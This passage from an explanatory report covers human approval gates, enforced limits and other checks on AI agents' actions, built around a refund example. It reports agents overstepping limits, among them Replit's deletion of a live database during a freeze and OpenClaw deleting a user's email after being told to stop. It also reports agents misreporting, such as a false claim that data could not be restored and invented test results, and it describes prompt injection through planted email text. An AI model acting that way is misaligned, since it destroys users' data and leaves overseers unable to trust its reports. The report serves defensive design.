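# Human approval and other checks between an AI agent's output and its actions

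## What stands between a model's output and its effect

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call software tools that change things outside the conversation. A chatbot that gets a refund policy wrong misinforms the customer, but an agent with access to the payment system can also send the money. Companies now let agents make payments, delete records, write to customers and change code. The check between a model's output and its effect may be a rule, a restricted environment, a second model, a person who approves the action, or a chance to undo it. There may also be no check. Whoever deploys the agent decides which checks to install and where.

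In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research and found no widely accepted definition of "agent". They quote definitions from OpenAI, which stresses that agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which stresses that models direct their own processes and tool use. For someone deciding on checks, the definition matters less than whether the system can take a consequential action, meaning one that affects money, data, systems or people outside the agent's own workspace.

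### How text becomes a refund

A retailer might use an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes that an $80 coat never arrived, the retailer's program sends the message to the model with a list of available tools, such as one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. (OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, includes refunds for lost orders among the first uses it suggests.) The model then produces text, which may include a tool call. This is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, here the refund tool, an order number and the amount. The retailer's program reads the request and runs the matching code, and the payment provider moves the money. The program then returns the result to the model, which either requests another tool or writes the closing reply to the customer.

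"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. A refund, for example, is first only a request, and other software can refuse it before the program issues it. Whether such a check exists depends on how the developer writes the program. The basic loop that Anthropic sets out for developers runs the requested tools and repeats until the model's output contains no more tool requests, without checking whether a refund is a good idea.

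The way a developer defines the tool provides some protection. OpenAI's guide recommends a strict mode that forces each call into the declared format, which guarantees that the refund amount is a number but not that it is the right one. The guide also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the customer opened the complaint from an order page, the program can supply the order number itself, so the model cannot refund somebody else's order, whatever it writes.

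Other tools give the retailer no chance to check a step before it runs. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, where one request can set off several searches or code runs before any response reaches the retailer's program, so the retailer usually sees those steps only after they have happened. A web search moves no money, but its results enter the text the model works from. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads to redirect it from the user's task. The complaint email can also carry such text, perhaps a line in white type saying that policy now grants loyal customers $800. The model receives both the retailer's instructions and the customer's email as text, and it may follow the email instead of the instructions.

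### Five ways to run the same agent

The retailer can keep the model fixed and still put it at very different distances from the money.

Suppose the agent has no refund tool and can only advise. An employee handles the complaint, asks the agent whether the policy covers a lost parcel, and makes any refund. A wrong answer costs money only if the employee acts on it.

If the agent drafts, it fills in the refund form and writes the reply to the customer, and the employee corrects both and submits them. This saves typing, but it also changes the employee's job from working out a refund to checking one that looks finished.

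The agent can also act after approval. It makes the tool call itself, but pauses at an approval gate until a person or another system allows the call to run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the saved state of the task. The retailer's application then approves or rejects the pending refund, and the same run resumes where it stopped, even hours later.

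If the agent acts while a person watches, the refund goes out at once. An employee monitors outgoing refunds on a screen and can press a button to stop the agent. This can prevent the next bad refund, but the employee will rarely be quick enough to stop the current one. If the agent acts alone, nobody checks the refund until a customer, a bank or an auditor complains.

Two phrases describe most of these arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the action can proceed, as the employee does when submitting a draft or approving a call. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. Practitioners use "human in the loop" more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions: aviation, where the operator prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person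 authorises a consequential action; and machine learning, where people's responses become training data. A vendor who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these, and collecting training data would not stop an agent from issuing a refund.

The Model Context Protocol specification (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that there always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. It does not require this, and it mandates no particular way for users to interact with tools. If a retailer connects its agent to the payment system through the protocol, someone still has to build the approval gate.

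### Steps are not checks

In this report, the working term "degree of separation" means a point between output and effect at which something other than the acting agent can stop or change the action. Examples include a check in the payment code that refuses any refund larger than the price of the order, a required approval from a manager, and an overnight hold during which the accounts team can cancel the transfer.

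There is no standard measure of the checks between an agent's output and its effect. Lassiter and Bent could not find even a standardised repository of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics. The nearest proposal is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which calls the evaluation of autonomy a "still missing" piece and sketches a procedure for it. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent passes a chosen threshold, and records the least involvement that was enough. This would measure how much help an agent needs to succeed, but a refund agent that needs no help would get the same score whether its refunds had to pass three checks or none.

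The number of steps in an agent's work does not show how well its actions are checked. Before issuing a refund, an agent may read the complaint, look up the order, fetch the courier's record, consult the policy, compute an amount, write a justification and pass the case to a second agent for formatting. If the refund can't be stopped at any of these steps, they give no more protection than a single step would. A long sequence may even hide problems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that in systems built from several models, with planners, executors and evaluators, the interaction between them can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output.

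Varun Raj, a cloud engineer, argues in TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution* that a model can read a request correctly, choose a permitted tool and perform a valid action, and the whole sequence can still be wrong for the business. He wants each decision to become an explicit record that can be checked against a policy or by a person before anything runs. The article is a practitioner's opinion and offers no measurements, but its central point holds without them, because a log entry written after a payment is made cannot stop it.

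A check can also be in the wrong place. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, automatic input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the retailer's reception agent passes a complaint to a refund agent and later writes the reply itself, neither kind of check covers the refund. The toolkit's guide recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. In the guide's own sample program, the approval step checks nothing. It prints a notice that approval is required for each pending action, and the next line approves the action. This is fine for showing how the parts connect, but a team that copied it into a live system would be approving every pending action without review.

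Checks also have to be independent of one another. Suppose a rule and a manager each miss one harmful refund in ten (the figures are invented). If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same refund one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But if the rule tests only the order value that the agent typed in, and the manager reads only the agent's summary, a planted email that fools the agent can corrupt both inputs. The pair may then miss as many as one in ten, no better than either alone. A rule that fetches the order value from the retailer's own database helps more than a cleverer rule that uses the agent's figure.

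A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. Unlike these other checks, it removes possible actions in advance instead of judging them. A refund agent that cannot reach the payroll files cannot leak them, even if an email has fooled it. But a sandbox cannot contain the refund itself. Ou (2026), in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, points out that payments, emails and calls to other companies' software have to reach real services to work. Ou's fallback for these actions is that the agent describes what it intends to do and a person approves it before the live run.

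### Scales of automation

Engineers were ranking such arrangements decades before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulators, became known for its scale of ten levels of automation. In the wording commonly used now, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 5, which almost exactly describes an approval gate on refunds, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

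A single scale of automation gives one rating to a system that does several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each class can range separately from fully manual to fully automatic. The refund agent might gather and analyse the order and courier records with no human involvement, propose an amount that an employee can change, and leave the release of the money entirely to that employee. The paper also warns that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination. The refund agent changes the employee's job in a small way, by adding drafts to inspect.

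Feng and colleagues rebuilt the scale for AI agents around the role of the user:

- As an **operator**, the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand.
- As a **collaborator**, the user shares planning and execution with the agent, and can take over.
- As a **consultant**, the user supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
- As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it is blocked, needs credentials or wants a consequential action signed off.
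- As an **observer**, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The scale assumes that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. However capable an agent is, it has little autonomy if it must ask before each action and a lot if it is left running in the background. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a firm's in-house agents by risk, adopts the scale's five roles and ties higher levels to stricter governance.

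Neighbouring levels of autonomy can differ little in practice. Feng and colleagues observe that if an agent needs only a simple approval to do what a fully autonomous agent does unaided, the two carry similar risks. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at the approver level. Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many routine requests, can cause it.

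A scale based on the user's role also leaves out most of the checks described above. If two refund agents are both at the observer level, they get the same rating even if one has a $50 cap and an overnight hold on every transfer and the other can use the company's account freely. An agent with an employee watching its monitor also gets the same rating as one whose monitor nobody has opened for months.

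The larger difficulty is that one agent may operate at different levels for different actions. The retailer's agent could read order records freely, send standard apologies while an employee watches, issue refunds of up to $50 on its own and larger ones with approval, and be unable to change a customer's bank details. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a developer can mark a tool as always needing approval, or supply a function that decides whether each call needs it based on the call's arguments. The four classes of Parasuraman and colleagues allow for some of this variation, but refunds of $8 and $8,000 both fall under implementing an action. A purchaser who is told that an agent is "level 4" therefore needs to know which tool calls that covers and up to what amount.

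### The maker-checker rule

Banks have long applied a similar check to human staff. Under the maker-checker rule, or four-eyes principle, one employee prepares a transaction and a different employee releases it. The bank's software prevents makers from releasing payments and checkers from releasing payments they entered themselves. Each payment waits in a queue until it is released. The rule catches typing errors, and a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice to get around it.

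An approval gate gives the agent the role of maker in a bank's maker-checker system, and a pending tool call closely resembles a payment queued for the checker's approval. The separation of rights is the part most worth copying. An agent that holds credentials for sending money is not a maker in the bank's sense, even if its instructions tell it to ask first. If the payment system withholds the right to send money, the agent still can't send it when a sentence planted in an email gets the model to ignore those instructions.

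The bank's pace of work and its separate records carry over less well to agents. An agent can fill the queue faster than any checker can read it, while a clerk prepares payments at human speed. The bank's checker also normally has the invoice or the client's instruction, separate from whatever the maker typed. A manager who sees "Refund $80, parcel lost" above a green button has only the agent's claim to go on. To make the manager's check as independent as the bank's, the retailer has to let the manager open the order and the courier's record without going through the agent.

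## Trace each path from output to effect

Before anyone can decide where a check belongs, they need a separate diagram of each action's path from the model's output to its effect. Each diagram shows who or what proposes the action, which credentials it uses, which checks it goes through, what executes it, and what it triggers in other systems.

Working backwards from the effect helps, because a drawing that starts from the agent's list of tools will miss paths that don't use them. For a refund, the effect is money leaving the retailer's account. The agent's refund tool can cause that, but so can an employee who can log in to the payment provider's website, or an overnight job that pays out on every parcel marked as lost.

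### The refund path in full

Take the $80 coat that never arrived. Suppose the retailer lets the agent refund up to $50 on its own, requires a manager's approval above that, and holds every payment overnight. The path then looks like this:

| Point on the path | Who or what acts, and with which credentials | What could stop the refund here |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The mail system passes the customer's email to the model. The sender has not proved who they are. | The retailer can accept claims only from customers who have logged in. |
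| Lookup | The program fetches the order with a read-only key. | The program can refuse to open another customer's order. |
| Proposal | The model writes a refund call for $80. It holds no credentials. | Nothing outside the agent. The call is still only text. |
| Rule | The program compares the call with the retailer's order database. | The rule can reject a refund above the price paid, or a second refund on one order. |
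| Approval | A manager opens the order and the courier's record with their own login. | The manager can reject the refund. |
| Execution | The program sends the refund to the payment provider with the payment key. | The provider can reject anything the key does not permit. |
| Hold | The payment waits in a queue overnight. | The accounts team can cancel it. |
| Effect | The customer receives $80. | Nothing. The retailer can only ask for the money back. |

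The path also branches, so one call can have several effects. When a refund call succeeds at this invented retailer, the program emails the customer, the stock system writes off the coat, and the claims system bills the courier. If the accounts team cancels the payment at midnight, the customer still has an email promising $80 and the courier still has a bill. Either those steps need to wait until the hold ends, or each needs its own way to be undone.

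The drawing should also show what happens when each check can't be completed. If the order database is down, the program might refuse all refunds, or skip the comparison and let them through. If no manager answers by evening, the refund might wait or expire. Programmers often settle these outcomes by accident, through the way their code happens to handle errors.

The order of the checks also matters. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a developer can add code that examines each tool call first and can block it. If that code allows the call, the software still applies the rules that deny calls or require approval. A retailer that writes its own program could easily let a refund skip a strict check because it passed an earlier, lenient one.

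The entry for each credential should describe everything it permits, whatever the agent is supposed to use it for. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy kept for testing, and misused a root token, a credential with full rights. A diagram of the intended task would have shown only the test copy, but the token also gave access to the live system and the backups. A payment key that can only refund existing orders limits the retailer's possible losses more than a key to the whole account does.

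### Instructions and enforced limits

A retailer can write "never refund more than $50 without approval" in the agent's instructions or put the same limit in the payment code. The model usually follows the instruction but can fail to. The payment code checks the limit after the model has written its call, so it rejects an unapproved $800 refund whether the model followed a planted sentence, misread the policy or forgot the instruction.

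Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The software enforces the permission rules, while the user's instructions shape what the model tries to do without changing what the software allows. Instructions are still necessary because much of what a retailer wants from an agent, such as a fair reading of an odd complaint, can't be written as a rule in code. But on the drawing, an instruction belongs beside the proposal as an influence on it, not as a point where something other than the model can stop the action.

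Course slides from UT Austin divide a coding agent's settings into what it can touch and when it must ask. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, instructed her agent to ask before acting, but nothing limited what it could touch. In February 2026 she had OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to make room. By Yue's account, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, the agent lost her instruction during the compaction.

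The agent then began deleting Yue's email in bulk. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing and telling it to stop, more and more forcefully, until 6:03, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, quotes the agent's later reply that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That seems to contradict Yue's explanation, but a model asked whether it remembers something may simply agree, so the reply is weak evidence either way. The remedy is the same whether or not the agent lost the instruction, because the instruction and Yue's stop messages were both text for the model to interpret. The task called only for suggestions, so the agent needed only read access, which would have prevented it from changing the mailbox even if it lost the instruction.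 A switch on her phone that cut off the agent's access would have limited the damage.

A similar failure had already occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform for building apps. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it himself.

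The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had the means to break it. According to SaaStr, Replit had no planning-only mode at the time, so the agent could destroy things even during a discussion of what to do next. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced such a mode, along with automatic separation of the development database from the live one. As a result, according to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads live data through a read-only copy, so protecting that data no longer depends on the agent obeying an instruction.

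### How often agents exceed what they were told

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents act beyond their authorisation when nothing outside the model prevents it. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instruction. They turned each case into a task with a written instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of the particular actions the user had not authorised. They then expanded the 44 tasks to 286 by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent.

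In one task, the user asks the agent to work out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts a reply containing sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. This run would pass a test that scored only the fix.

The team ran all 286 tasks with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment did not block the unauthorised action, but the agent could always finish the task without it. A simulated user answered the agent's questions, refused any unauthorised proposal, and otherwise stayed silent. Another model then judged the runs, and a human annotator who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authorisation in 97.

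Agents went outside their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best of the 24 combinations to 26.6% for the worst. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). Of the 6,327 runs in which the agent finished the job, 1,209 included an unauthorised action.

In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious text (17.6%). Ordinary pressure includes a vague instruction, an approved procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut, or a tempting item next to the one the user asked about. For example, an agent asked to refund one late parcel might notice two others on the customer's account and refund those as well. A filter that looks for planted text would miss this because the customer's email contains none.

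Agents did something unauthorised in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the kind of task, but they warn against reading it as cause and effect. Real users may also be slow to answer or tired of being asked. The simulated user never permitted an unauthorised action, even in the runs where the agent asked something first. An agent that chooses when to ask can ask about one thing and then do another, whereas an approval gate holds the particular call until somebody answers.

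Zhang and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. They built the tasks from known failures and deliberately added pressure, so the rate in ordinary office work could be much lower. It could also be higher in some places, since the judge counted only the actions listed in advance for each task, and no run went beyond 35 turns. The 19.2% is best read as a reason to avoid relying on an instruction alone to prevent seriously harmful actions.

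### What failed in 290 reports

Real deployments usually enforce some limits, and these fail in their own ways. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness not yet shown to cause harm. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. The counts therefore show how things went wrong in the cases people chose to report, but they are weak evidence of how often agents damage files.

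The researchers assigned causes to the model, the software around it and the user, and a report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168 reports. In 56 of those, it failed to follow the user's instructions because it ignored them (38 reports), because they had dropped out of its context (28), or both. Yue believes her instructions dropped out of context. Failures of the surrounding software contributed to more reports, 218.

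Many of the software failures occurred because a check covered one path but left another open. In 77 reports, the agent could get around a rule on its file tools by using the command line. If the software blocked the tool for reading a file, for example, the agent could display the same file with a standard command. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that a control on one path to a file does not automatically cover the other. Filters on the commands themselves failed in 52 reports, because there are many ways to write a deletion and a filter has to recognise them all. For each check on the drawing, the retailer should therefore ask whether the agent has another route to the same effect. A $50 cap in the refund tool does little to limit refunds if the agent also has a web browser and a saved login for the payment provider.

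User review was involved in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do (some reports involved both). A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In both groups of reports, the product had an approval gate, but it did not stop the action. The drawing has to show the settings people actually use, and someone should recheck them a month after launch.

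Asking the agent what happened is a poor way to check the drawing. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Varun Raj's article in TechTarget recommends a continuous record of the context the system used, its decision and the action executed. With such a record, the retailer can check whether twenty refunds from last week each went through the checks on the drawing. It can also submit refunds that should fail, one for each check, and see where they stop.

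### When a person carries out the advice

An agent with no tools for changing a system can still cause a change if a person follows its advice. In March 2026 The Information reported such an incident at Meta, and a company spokesperson confirmed it. A software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, another employee followed the inaccurate advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data that they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that no user data had been mishandled.

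The spokesperson blamed the human side, saying that the agent had only provided a response, under a notice that it was automated, and that the engineer who acted on it could have done other checks. That is partly fair, but posting the response was still a consequential action, because it reached colleagues outside the agent's workspace who would read it and act on it. It went out without approval. Readers could tell from the notice that the advice was automated, but the notice didn't help them see that it was wrong.

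Amazon also called an outage in December 2025 "user error", after the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make the changes (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*). The company said that AI did not cause a later incident and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. The last remark is useful for tracing a path because it identifies a missing limit, which would have reduced the impact whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

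At the retailer, the path through a person may have fewer checks than the path through the agent. Suppose an employee follows the agent's wrong advice and sends an $800 refund from the payment provider's website. If the retailer built the price comparison and the approval gate into the agent's program, neither applies to this refund, which goes through on the employee's login. Limits set at the payment provider apply to both paths.

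### When one agent hands work to another

Say the refund agent can't settle a complaint and passes it to a finance agent that also pays suppliers. The $50 cap is enforced only in the refund tool, so it doesn't apply when the refund agent messages the finance agent instead. The finance agent then pays with its own, wider credentials. It may also trust the request because it came from another agent, although the wording started in a customer's email. The same problem occurs in ordinary software, where security engineers call a program a confused deputy if it has the right to act and someone without that right gets it to act for them.

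Restrictions can also be lost during the handover. If the refund agent summarises the case and leaves out "wait for the manager", the finance agent doesn't receive that instruction. It is safer to send the restriction as data that the payment code checks, such as an order number and an approval record that only the manager's login can create. For this task, the finance agent should also have no more rights than the refund agent had.

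There is little evidence on how often delegation goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that failures which emerge only after long chains of delegation may not appear in their short runs. Until someone measures this, it's worth giving each handover its own line on the drawing, with the second agent's credentials next to it. It also helps to confirm which of the first agent's checks still run after the handover.

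### When an approved change starts an automatic process

An approver sees a proposed change, but its effect may depend on software that reacts to it later. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website, and a small setup mistake on a new laptop left his automation unable to distinguish the live system from what was safe to delete. Nolan reports that instead of cleaning up duplicates, it erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support and blamed himself for letting the agent both make and execute the changes. A reviewer might have caught the deletion, but only by looking at what the automation was about to remove, because "clean up the duplicates" would have sounded harmless.

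Replit separates the development and live databases but deliberately leaves a path of this kind between them. The agent can't modify the live database, but it can change the structure of the development one, and Replit applies those structural changes to the live database when the user publishes the app. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, the column's data is lost. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. That approval is the last check between the agent's edit and the live records, so it needs more care than a user might expect from a button labelled "publish".

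The retailer's overnight job, which refunds every parcel marked as lost, creates the same kind of path. Suppose the agent asks to change a courier's shipment from "delayed" to "lost", and a manager approves because the change itself moves no money. If the shipment holds 300 parcels worth $80 each, the job refunds $24,000 that night. Neither the agent's cap nor the manager's review applies to those refunds, because the agent never asked for a refund. A limit on what the job can pay out in one night would catch this, as well as an employee's mistake in the same status field.

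## Decide which actions must wait for approval

The retailer has to decide which of the agent's actions must wait for approval, because having a person check almost every step of a refund would be slow and would risk approval fatigue.

### Four ratings, four treatments

The decision should depend on a tool call's arguments as well as the tool, since refunds of $8 and $8,000 use the same tool. Each call needs four ratings.

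The first rating is how easily the action can be reversed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative models to write, defend and test software, treats reversibility as the most important criterion for how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". The second rating is the size of the possible loss, including any loss caused by other systems' responses. The third is who bears the loss. The retailer can choose to risk its own $50, but a customer whose address leaks never agreed to the risk. The last is whether the effect leaves the organisation, because undoing a sent email or payment usually takes someone else's cooperation.

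The ratings lead to one of four treatments. The retailer can forbid the action by withholding the tool or the credential, allow it, allow it within limits that software enforces, or make the agent ask and wait at an approval gate. The invented retailer might sort six calls like this:

| Tool call | Can the retailer undo it? | Loss if wrong, and who bears it | Leaves the organisation? | Treatment |
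|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order in the complaint | Nothing to undo | Small while the data stays inside | No | Allow |
| Send an apology | No | Confusion, for the customer | Yes | Allow within limits: approved wording, one per complaint |
| Refund up to $50 | Until the overnight hold ends | Up to $50, for the retailer | Yes | Allow within limits: amount and daily total |
| Refund above $50 | Until the overnight hold ends | The price of the order, for the retailer | Yes | Ask |
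| Mark a shipment of 300 parcels as lost | Until the overnight job pays out | $24,000, for the retailer | Not at first | Ask |
| Change a customer's bank details | Yes, but not payments already sent | Later refunds, for the customer | Not at first | Forbid |

The shipment status and the bank details are both database fields that an employee could change back in seconds, so a rule that considered only whether an edit is reversible would let the agent change both without approval. Both changes rate badly because of what happens after the edit. The change to the bank details also rates badly because the customer bears the loss if it is wrong.

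The order in which software applies the treatments also matters. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that applies the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and sends everything else to a person. If the retailer later adds a tool for issuing vouchers and forgets to rate it, the agent needs a person's approval to use it. Huang and Zhou also warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

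Limits need to cover totals as well as single actions. Three hundred refunds of $49 come to $14,700, and none of them reaches a $50 cap. Approving a limit also approves every action inside it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls the permitted region a delegation envelope and compares it with how institutions already approve rules instead of each act. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must escalate or abstain outside it. When software can only estimate whether an action lies inside, the paper requires more confidence for more severe actions.

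Sometimes there isn't enough time for a person to review an action before approving it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time left for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If a retailer's van leaves in two minutes and checking an order takes five, nobody can check the agent's request to pull a parcel in time. The retailer has to either let the agent act within limits without approval or not give it the job.

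### What Operator asked about

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company assessed the risks of Operator, a product that used a web browser on a person's behalf. OpenAI rated tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result.

Operator restricted actions in three tiers. It asked for confirmation before finishing actions such as purchases and emails. On sensitive sites, such as email services, it worked only in "watch mode", which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode is an example of allowing an action within limits, in this case only while the user is present. Operator refused some tasks outright, including banking transactions and stock trades.

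To see what these safeguards had to deal with, OpenAI ran the model without them on 100 tasks resembling expected use. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes, and the other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient
- two bulk removals of email labels
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food order

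Requiring approval only for payments and outgoing messages would have missed three of the five. The medication reminder is the most awkward case, because creating a calendar entry is normally harmless and easy to undo, but the content of this one made it dangerous.

With the safeguards in place, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, on a test of 607 tasks, and refused 94% of the tasks it was meant to refuse. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduce risk by about 90%. But the 92% measures how often the agent asked, and a user can confirm a mistake. If users noticed half of the mistakes they were shown (an invented figure), confirmation would stop about 46% of the mistakes in actions that need it.

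ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, did better at asking for approval before the most consequential actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it asked before 91% of all relevant actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. The rate was 100% for payments and changes to access permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. However, the agent refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 92% and 98% for two versions of Operator. All these rates measure trained behaviour, which is no substitute for a limit in the payment code.

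### A yes-or-no button or a form to edit

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers two forms of human validation in Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains them using the example of an assistant that books time off.

With user confirmation, the agent pauses before running a chosen function, and the application shows the employee the function and its values, such as three days from 14 April. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, the function runs if the employee replies CONFIRM and doesn't run if they reply DENY. Looking up the remaining balance needs no confirmation.

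With return of control, the agent prepares a request and passes it to the application, which can show it as an editable form. For example, an employee who notices that their leave request starts on a Sunday can correct the date before submitting the form. The application, not the agent, then carries out the request.

If users can edit a request after the agent has checked it, their changes can bypass the check. In AWS's example, the agent verifies that three days off fit within an employee's balance of five, and the employee then changes the three to 100. Only the booking system can catch this, since the agent has finished checking. A retailer that lets managers edit refunds therefore has to run its price comparison after the edit.

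*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) offers some evidence on when a plain yes is enough. The study gave agents simulated tasks and answered all their questions with a fixed approval. Of 227 questions, 120 only asked for permission, and the agent then acted in 117 of those cases. In the other 107, the agent suggested a different action, asked about timing, or also needed a fact from the user. After the fixed yes, it went ahead in only a third of the timing cases and 65% of those that offered an alternative. A question that a yes doesn't answer, such as "Refund the coat or send a new one?", needs a form or a text box.

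AWS's current guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sets out approval tiers for organisations to adapt. Agents can read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external messages need stricter approval. If nobody answers in time, the safe default is usually to block the action. AWS insists that fixed rules assign actions to tiers, because text that manipulates the agent could also cause a language model to rate a dangerous request as harmless.

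Sending every low-risk change to a reviewer is hard to reconcile with AWS's own warning about rubber-stamp approvals. AWS's solution is a standing approval, where a reviewer accepts a pattern once and later actions that match it proceed without another review. AWS says each standing approval should be revocable and tied to a specific command, set of values or resource. For example, a standing approval for "refunds under $50 on orders the courier has marked as lost" is an ordinary limit, while one for "refunds" would remove the approval step for every refund.

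Most products combine several of these treatments. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 accept written policies. The fact that companies ship these controls doesn't prove that they work. Wang and colleagues complain that "always allow" buttons keep widening what an agent may do, with nothing to narrow it again.

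### When a review is worth its cost

The ratings leave a wide middle ground of actions that could go wrong but usually don't. For those, an organisation can compare the loss that review prevents with what review costs. Review pays when

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × r × v

where

- p is the chance that the action is harmful
- q is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops
- L is the loss from a harmful action
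- c is the cost of one review, including the delay
- r is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops
- v is the value lost when that happens

The rule comes from comparing the average loss per action with and without review. Without review, the average loss is p × L. With review, it is c for the review itself, plus p × (1 − q) × L from harmful actions that the reviewer misses, plus (1 − p) × r × v from harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. Review is worthwhile if the second total is smaller, and rearranging that inequality gives the rule.

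The four ratings mainly affect L. If the retailer can undo an action, L shrinks to the cost of undoing it. L must also include any loss that customers bear, or the retailer will review too few actions. p should be the chance of harm that remains after the other checks, because a person adds nothing by stopping a refund that the payment code would have rejected anyway.

Suppose that one payment in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.1%) and that each harmful payment costs $5,000. A review takes three minutes of someone paid $40 an hour, so it costs $2. The reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of harmless payments, and each wrong refusal loses $20. These numbers are invented, but the two catch rates below come from a source covered in the discussion of whether to use a person or a model as reviewer.

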